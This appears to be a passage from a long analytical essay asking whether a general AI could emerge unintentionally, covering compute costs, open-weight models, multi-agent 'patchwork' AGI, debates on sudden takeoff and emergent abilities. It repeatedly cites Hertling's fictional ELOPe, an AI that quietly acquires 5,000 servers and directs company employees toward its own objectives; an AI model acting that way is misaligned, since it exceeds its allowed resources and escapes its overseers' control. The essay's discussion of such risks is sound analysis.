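The present surplus of computing power would be enormous if the missing program needed little of it to run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision AI developers use. By Carlsmith's central estimate, Colossus 2 has the processing power of about 1.5 million brains, although memory and communication between chips would also limit what it could run. The AI safety researcher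 Steven Byrnes expects somebody to find a new learning method that needs little computing power, which would make this surplus very important.

Language models have not followed this pattern so far. Their developers trained each new model on nearly the largest clusters they could get, so ability rose along with the hardware instead of lagging behind it. A smaller overhang remains, because a cluster that has spent months training a model can then run many copies of it.

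### Who paid for the computing power

Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. This is close to Hertling's 1.47, though partly by coincidence, since he measured the speed of personal computers and ignored price. His belief that the trend would continue past each supposed physical limit looks justified.

Yet cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Better value for money, at 1.49-fold a year, would account for a factor of about 11 over six years. The remaining factor of roughly 900 came from using more chips and running them for longer, which raised training costs about 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the record cost of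 a training run, which rose from less than a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the training runs that produced its released models. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating training data. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* shows that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years and reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

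Hertling left supercomputers out of his spreadsheet because ordinary people can't experiment on them, and that choice misled him. He was right that computing power would matter enormously, but companies with billions to spend acquired it on a large scale long before hobbyists could.

Better methods and data mattered too. By one widely used estimate, developers in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to train a language model to the same standard. Over about a decade, developers increased the compute they used by roughly seven factors of ten, and better methods had the same effect as increasing it by four more.

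Even those four may depend on hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested cut compute by less than a factor of 10, and they estimate from other studies that the rest cut it by less than another factor of 10. The total at small scale is therefore under 100, far below 22,000. Most of the remaining savings seem to appear only in large models. For example, an LSTM, the older design behind Google's email features, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

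If this is right, much of the apparent progress in methods came from applying a few good ideas on ever larger machines, which would fit Hertling's theory fairly well. It would also mean that hobbyists gained the least from those ideas. But the result is shaky. Epoch AI's review of this research, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments across a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute. It also suggests that better training data, which the experiments did not cover, may explain a large share of the gains.

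### Could a small group train one now?

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, but researchers disagree widely about how fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of 60, counting only the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far.

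These differences compound quickly. If a model costs $300 million to train today, the cost of matching it later, ignoring cheaper chips, would be:

| Yearly fall in compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $150 million | $75 million | $37.5 million |
| 10 times | $30 million | $3 million | $300,000 |
| 50 times | $6 million | $120,000 | $2,400 |

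In the bottom row, a keen amateur could train today's best model at home before the end of 2029, while in the top row it would still take a well-funded company. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, treats the faster case as a real possibility and warns that one consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The table probably makes small groups look more capable than they are. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency improves more slowly for people with little compute. Some of the improvement also depends on having larger models already. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, but somebody had to train the large model first.

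Finding a new method is harder for a small group than copying one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the most important ones took a lot of compute to develop and test. An amateur might still think of the next one, but would struggle to show that it works. On this evidence, small groups are likely to reach each level of AI ability some time after the big companies, when people already know it is possible.

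### Downloading a model instead

A small group can avoid the cost of training by using an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best commercial ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

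Several leading open models since 2024 were likewise two to six months behind when they came out. The true gap is probably somewhat longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. In hacking and computer security, the gap was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The overall gap may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models would be nine months behind if American companies stopped others from distilling their models.

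Even nine months is a short time for such an expensive technology to become free to download, but the larger models still take a lot of hardware to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 AI chips for serving it to users. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 below. A university department or a small company could rent the hardware for the larger models, but few hobbyists own it.

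Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a hobbyist to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. These models exceed Hertling's forecast that a personal computer would be able to run Watson by about 2025, because they can write, translate and program in addition to answering questions.

He was wrong about who would make it. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) reports that the strongest open models come from heavily funded companies. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion in one funding round, and Moonshot about $2 billion. These companies release the finished parameters but keep most of the training data and code private. Volunteers adapt the models, compress them to fit smaller machines and connect them to other software.

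The cost of training makes it very unlikely that an email team like the one in Hertling's novel would train a leading model from scratch as a side effect of its work, since somebody would have to approve hundreds of millions of dollars. Even in the novel, the vice president of operations notices how many servers ELOPe uses long before ELOPe becomes intelligent. But a programmer in David's position today would not need to train a model. He could download one that was about three months behind the best, connect it to the company's mail and type in a goal. If each of the 5,000 servers that ELOPe acquires held eight modern AI chips, together they could run more than 600 copies of Kimi K3.

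## Can existing parts add up to a general AI without a new idea?

Running 600 copies of a downloaded model gets more work done, but it doesn't necessarily make new kinds of work possible. For existing parts to add up to a general AI, the combination has to do things that none of the parts can do alone. Some researchers expect this to happen through ordinary engineering. Others think today's AI lacks something essential that no arrangement of existing parts will supply.

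### General ability as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described the first view in 2019 under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He expected companies to go on building AI for limited jobs, such as translating documents, designing circuits or developing further AI services. Because some services could develop whatever others were missing, the collection could take on nearly any task, although no single program in it would be a general AI. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites Drexler as a forerunner and summarises his claim as saying that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating such services than from one all-purpose agent.

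Brian Tomasik, an essayist who calls his view similar to Drexler's, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that general AI will probably look like an amplified version of present trends in computing. A computer already has programs for particular jobs, such as playing music, and programs that coordinate other programs, such as the operating system. Most users don't know what many of these programs do. Tomasik expects both kinds of automation to spread until little is left to automate. He points out that programs have already become more general in steps. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games could learn many games instead of one, and OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions without special training in any of these tasks.

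His main reason for expecting small steps is that intelligence, like an economy, seems to come from a large number of interacting parts. Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally important industries. In one year, one of them grows by 10,000%, to 101 times its former size, while the others grow by 2%. The whole economy then grows by a factor of

0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 2

Explosive growth in one industry only doubles the economy's total, though it would still be remarkable for a real economy to double in a year. Tomasik contrasts this with aircraft and nuclear weapons, which rest on fairly simple physical principles and improved abruptly.

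The example depends on adding the parts together, but many tasks don't work that way. Somebody who runs a company has to plan, negotiate, keep accounts and notice when things go wrong, and being superb at three of these does not make up for being hopeless at the fourth. An AI with 99 of 100 necessary abilities might be unable to run the company at all, so gaining the last one could make a large difference at once. Tomasik accepts that neither side has a conclusive argument.

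### How a patchwork could become general

Tomašev and colleagues develop the idea furthest. They suggest that general ability may appear first in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is general on its own, and they call this a patchwork AGI.

The network needs agents with different skills. Their skills can differ because of their models, their tools or their scaffolding, which is the software that guides the model through a task. Scaffolding that builds in knowledge of one field often makes an agent worse at others. Price also encourages specialisation. The best general model costs more than most jobs justify, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough.

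An orchestrator then divides up the work. In the paper's example, someone asks for a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then summarises the results. Together the agents can do financial analysis, which none of them could do alone.

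For this to happen outside a single company's software, agents need a common way to find and communicate with one another. Two protocols already exist: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent. Without a shared protocol, programmers might have to write a separate connection for every pair of agents, which comes to 1,225 connections for fifty agents. A shared protocol reduces that to one connection per agent.

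Finally, delegation has to be cheap. If finding and paying another agent costs more than the help is worth, the network stays sparse. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and computers, which firms adopted slowly because they first had to reorganise around them. But if standards reduce the cost to almost nothing, the network could quickly become much denser.

The change could therefore be gradual, with agents acquiring their skills one by one. It could also be sudden, if the skills were already spread across the network and somebody introduced an orchestrator much better at choosing the right agent and tools for each piece of work. The network before then would resemble a hardware overhang, with unused combinations of skills in place of unused chips. Tomašev and colleagues add that an automated process might introduce the new orchestrator, and that a patchwork might not need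 one if agents borrow or buy skills from each other directly.

The patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network of agents as a general AI, in a weaker sense, if it hired humans for narrow or physical tasks, as long as the agents set the objectives. ELOPe uses Avogadro's employees this way for much of the novel.

This is the serious proposal closest to Hertling's story. Every company in the network could be trying to sell a modest product, and a general AI could emerge without anyone intending it or immediately recognising it. But a single large language model can already search, read filings, write code and summarise, so agents A to D could be four copies of one model with different instructions. Much of the generality would then come from the model, which its developers made general on purpose.

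Single models have also improved since the paper appeared, which leaves less for a patchwork of agents to add. One of the paper's reasons for looking beyond single models was that most had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. By November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours.

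### Twenty steps in a row

A network that passes work from one agent to the next also passes on mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance rises to 82%, but a task with 200 such steps succeeds only 13% of the time.

Checking changes these figures a great deal. Suppose a checker looks at each step, notices 90% of failures and orders one more attempt when it finds one. The step can now succeed on the first attempt or the second:

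0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.993

A run of 20 such steps succeeds 86% of the time. The table gives the chance of completing all 20 steps with checkers of different quality, if each step can be retried once.

| Success per attempt | No checker | Notices half of failures | Notices 90% | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 86% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

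Adding a good checker to a 95% agent therefore helps slightly more than replacing it with a 99% agent. This makes the sudden case that Tomašev and colleagues describe easier to believe. A company that added a checker to its existing agents could raise its success rate on a long task from 36% to 86%, which would look like a new ability to anyone who saw only the finished work.

These sums use the same chance of success for a second attempt as for the first, which is optimistic. An agent that has misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again, and a checker built on the same model may misunderstand it too. Checking also works better in some fields than in others. Software can test a program or verify a formal proof almost perfectly, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. So a patchwork should become reliable at programming and mathematics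 well before it does at management.

### Do groups of agents do better than one?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups of agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In some groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others, they debated, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. Groups and single agents had the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

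The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Single agent's success | Best group's success | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Orchestrator |
| Browsing the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debate |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debate |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | Separate work |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Orchestrator and debate |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Orchestrator and debate |

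Groups of agents did 81% better than the single agent at financial analysis, but 39% to 70% worse at planning in the game Minecraft. Across all tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse on average.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news while another reads the filings and a third studies the company's operations. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and placing the six blocks. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages. Tomašev and colleagues' financial report is therefore an example of the work that suits groups best.

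Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, groups will become less useful as the models improve. Stronger models did better in every arrangement, but performance rose in proportion to their strength, with no sign of a sudden jump in groups of strong models.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for groups of agents as for a single agent. By another measure, based on records of the agents' work, mistakes caused 17.2 times as much extra work in groups without any cross-checking as in a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in groups where an orchestrator checked the work. But this measure did not help to predict success once the researchers took other factors into account.

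The experiment is a fair test of whether several agents are generally cleverer than one, and the answer is no. It is a weaker test of the patchwork hypothesis because the groups had at most four agents, and the single agent had every tool that the group had, so no agent brought a skill that the others lacked. Real companies can also spend more on a group than on a single agent. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old.

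Larger groups have problems of their own. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, notes that earlier researchers attributed these problems to duplicated work, a lack of variety and the growing effort of coordination. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

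*Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also makes a theoretical case for specialists. It compares one model that learns everything with a router that sends each problem to one of K specialists. With N training examples, the single model's error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), where D measures how complicated the whole range of problems is. The specialists' error shrinks as K × N^(−1/d), where d measures how complicated the most complicated speciality is. For example, with a trillion examples, ten specialists, D = 12 and d = 4, these formulas give errors of 0.1 for the single model and 0.01 for the specialists.

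But Liao and colleagues assume that the router rarely makes a mistake, and that the single model can't use anything the specialities have in common. The second assumption fits language models poorly. One large model replaced the 50,000 small ones that Perkins imagined for ELOPe largely because what it learns about one topic helps it with the rest.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that language models supply a necessary store of patterns but lack a layer that finds the relevant ones, checks the reasoning, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to accept an answer. In one test, every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after being given just two examples in which a minus sign meant "plus". A small change in instructions can therefore switch a model abruptly from one pattern to another.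 But the models could already add, so the test is evidence that better coordination can bring out existing skills, not that it can create missing ones.

### Byrnes's missing idea

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who expects a learning method that needs little computing power, thinks coordination will not be enough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he gives the example of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He expects language models will never manage this, whatever tools, training or scaffolding people add. Groups of humans do it without help from any cleverer species, so he concludes that some other way of learning must exist.

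Byrnes looks for the missing idea in the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as roughly one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to be simple enough for the human genome to specify, and it changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet people with the same brain that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found and that language models lack.

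Byrnes thinks this method would arrive suddenly because of how it learns. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human writing, but he thinks imitation makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. The new method would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The method would look useless for a long time, and by the time it could do anything that language models can't, the difficult part would be over.

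Byrnes guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He expects the step to take between zero and two years of calendar time, with zero being the case where a single training run crosses the whole gap. He also thinks one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level system. If so, tens of thousands of people and organisations could do it once they knew the method, and the first to succeed might not have released any product beforehand.

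If Byrnes is right, the most important part is missing, so the claim that the parts are available is false. His argument does support the idea that a general AI could arrive suddenly and by surprise. It gives little support to the idea that someone could build one unintentionally while writing something like an email feature, because he expects the discovery to come from researchers who are trying to replace language models with something more powerful. Those researchers might still be astonished by how well their program worked, like the researcher in Vinge's essay.

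### Would the missing idea arrive all at once?

An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but says Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases could have been invented much earlier. He also compares the missing idea to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

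The comparison was good in 2025, and it still shows that a hard problem can remain unsolved despite decades of effort. But the way this problem was resolved damages another part of Byrnes's argument. He had predicted that language models would remain research tools, like search engines and programming libraries, and would not become researchers themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other recent results from AI, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a machine-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. It now seems quite likely that today's kind of AI would help to find any new method. Byrnes replies that it hardly matters who finds the method if what follows is equally abrupt.

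Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes that the change would be so abrupt in a comment on *Foom and Doom 1*. He argues that somebody will have an inefficient version of the new method before anyone has an efficient one, and that companies will run it on enormous clusters and combine it with language models to get results earlier. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will have used a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Language models also have a simple core, which he thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but they took years to develop.

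Greenblatt also questions the AlphaZero comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from weak to superhuman, and the earlier ones relied on human knowledge. He estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computing power. A company with a large data centre could manage that increase much more easily than somebody with a single chip.

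Another commenter argues that evolution works by small improvements, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method can't be something that does nothing until it is complete. Someone else replies that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. This seems a good reply to the argument from evolution, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about inefficient versions.

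Greenblatt expects the transition to take from six months to a few years, and Byrnes expects up to two years, so their estimates overlap. They differ more about what the world would see in the meantime. Greenblatt expects that powerful, expensive systems would come first and that people would be using them, while Byrnes thinks there might be nothing to see except some unimpressive research papers. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, repeat his related argument that if progress with current methods stalled, the big AI companies would all start looking for a new method and would be more likely to find it than somebody in a basement.

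### Can a language model keep learning?

The answer depends largely on whether language models lack something that humans have. Byrnes's main candidate is the ability to keep learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can take in new information only as text in its prompt. For each word it writes, the model passes that text through a fixed number of layers of calculation.

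In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, because it would need to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors, and it has too few layers to build up all these ideas from nothing each time it writes a word. A student would take weeks to read the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so she could understand the later chapters.

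A critic in the discussion replies that the model can write notes to itself. Each note could summarise what the model had just worked out, worded so that the early layers could interpret it quickly, and training could make the model better at writing such notes. Byrnes answers that the notes only add to the textbook and are just as unintelligible to a model that has not learned the subject. Another participant mentions a Sakana AI method that quickly turns a document into a small change to a model's parameters, but Byrnes does not count this as the kind of learning he means.

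Nobody has run the experiment, so the question remains open. Even if Byrnes is right, the limit may matter less than he thinks. His critic points out that models have already learned the well-developed concepts of AI research in training, and that a system might automate most of that research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. A developer can also collect what a model's copies have learned and train the next version on it. This is slower and clumsier than the way a student learns, but it needs no new idea. A commenter on another copy of *Foom and Doom 1* expects general AI to be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM", which could include a better memory.

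### From a translation program to agents

Language models show how far accumulation can go. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer as a better way to translate text. Unlike the older LSTM, a transformer processes all the words in a sentence together and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give the others. In "The server failed because it overheated", a transformer can learn to connect "it" strongly with "server". Graphics chips are good at this parallel work, so developers could train transformers on far more text.

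The next steps mostly kept the transformer design and changed how people trained and used it. OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next word of general text, and then trained larger ones on more text. Developers used people's ratings of the models' answers to train them to follow instructions. Later they gave the models problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. They also connected the models to search engines, files and programming tools. A simple program can turn a model into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for an action, carrying out the action and giving it the result.

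Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides this history into one important idea and a lot of other work. He thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and getting its settings right, have increased training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. The largest was perhaps "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each word and improves efficiency by a factor of two or three.

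Byrnes tests this on nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from making better use of the chips and 8 from better training text. He calls this split only a plausible guess. If it is about right, better training text reduced the cost more than better learning methods did.

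Researchers disagree about whether small improvements explain the rest. Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes less than 10% of the gains to small innovations. It attributes most of the gains to innovations that save more as models grow, above all the transformer.

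Efficiency is also an incomplete measure of progress. A commenter on the first version of Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, argues that training on checkable answers made possible advanced mathematics, programming and tool use that had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, this training was more than a minor refinement. The underlying method, learning by trial and error, is decades old, and AlphaGo Zero had already used it to learn Go, where a computer can identify the winner of each game. The new step was to apply the method to a language model's written reasoning.

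The transformer is therefore the only step that clearly counts as a new design, and the rest look like older ideas applied to it with more data and computing power. Most of the parts of today's agents already existed in 2018, but nobody could have proved that then or listed which parts would matter. This record makes it more likely that combining and scaling up existing parts will also close the remaining gaps, but one of them could still require a new design as important as the transformer.

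It also offers the nearest real parallel to Hertling's email program. The transformer began as a design for translation software, an everyday product, and became the basis of systems that write code and prove theorems. But AI companies deliberately trained larger and more general models in the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT; the transformer did not grow into those systems while it was translating.

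## Can an AI gain abilities that nobody designed?

AI companies trained those larger models on purpose, but they did not choose every skill the models acquired. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could add three-digit numbers, although its developers had trained it only to predict text and written no code for arithmetic. Smaller models of the same design could hardly add at all. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* to illustrate how developers can calculate in advance how well a model will perform on average without knowing what it will be able to do.

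### A smooth average

Developers measure average performance by the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 90% gives 0.11, and 100% gives zero. Developers average these losses over a large amount of text.

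The average falls very regularly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), write the relationship, known as a scaling law, as

L(N) = (N ÷ c)^α

Here L(N) is the average loss per token of a model with N parameters, c is a positive constant for that family of models, and α is a negative number that determines how fast the loss falls. If α were −0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a loss 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79 times as high, and each further tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 21%. Laws of the same form, with different constants, relate the loss to compute and to the amount of training data. Ganguli and colleagues compare parameters, compute and data to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because too little of any one limits the result. They also think these laws encouraged companies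 to build large models, since a company could estimate what it would get before paying for training.

A model's average loss is a poor measure of any single skill. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem. If the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, the probability of a right answer rises from under 1% to 90%, but the average loss over all text falls by only about 0.000005.

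GPT-3's arithmetic improved almost as sharply. According to Ganguli and colleagues, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. They found a similar pattern in DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

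### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples is three-digit addition and subtraction, which appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and about 2.3 × 10²² training operations.

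Their most instructive example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in a sentence about rivers and one about money. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design or the training method might be at fault, and proposed trying a model that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-3's developers had therefore underestimated the effect of increasing scale.

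Some techniques also worked only in models above a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help with maths problems until models had roughly 100 billion parameters.

These sizes can change. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA soon beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. The amounts of compute also look small now. If each of ELOPe's 5,000 extra servers had eight H100 chips, together they could perform 2.3 × 10²² operations in about ten minutes and 2.5 × 10²⁴ in about 17 hours, though real training runs would take longer because they don't reach the chips' full speed. A large company could now cross the thresholds of 2022 without much effort, whatever it was training the model for.

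### Did the scoring create the jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Small error rates multiply here as they do in an agent's 20-step task. If an answer has ten symbols and earns a point only if all ten are right, and each is independently right with probability p, the model earns the point with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per symbol | Wrong symbols per answer, on average | Answers wholly right |
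|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily, but the last column rises sharply. A model that got 60% of symbols right would score 0.6%, which would probably look like zero on a test of 100 questions. The scaling law gives p = e^(−L), where L is now the loss on these symbols, so a smooth fall in that loss is enough to produce what looks like a sudden new ability.

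Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they still counted wrong answers but asked many more questions, even the small models were right slightly more often than chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed cases came. Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent there were scored either by an exact match with the right answer or by a multiple-choice mark of one or zero. Finally, they produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

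Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching could disguise small improvements, and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores were still near chance. But they didn't think scoring could fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer with every symbol right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is just as abrupt, since the mark changes from zero to one when the model gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one.

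### Jumps under gentler scores

People who use a program often need the whole answer to be right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the score that matters for practical and policy purposes may be all or nothing. An email that requests 200 servers for the wrong department is useless, even if every other word is perfect. A researcher who counts wrong symbols can therefore foresee an ability that would probably surprise a customer who sees only finished answers.

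There is also evidence that some sharp changes remain under gentler scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their loss with their results on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, results improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and maths word problems in both languages), the models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 11%.

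For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right option, which has no sudden cut-off, and still found the threshold. But results climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the curve shows a bend more than a jump. Somebody watching such a model would see no improvement for a long time, then have a while to react as results improved.

One of the sceptics later found that gentle scores don't always make results predictable either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice results are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 4% and the best wrong option 3%, with the rest going to text that isn't on the list. The model gets the mark. A larger model gives them 6% and 7%, so it loses the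 mark even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. To forecast the result, a researcher has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too. On one set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions. Once the researchers compared that probability with those of the listed wrong answers, the result rose closely with compute for only about 40%.

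*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps in ability but not all. This seems right. The jump in arithmetic, the most famous example, seems to come mostly from the scoring.

### Luck in training

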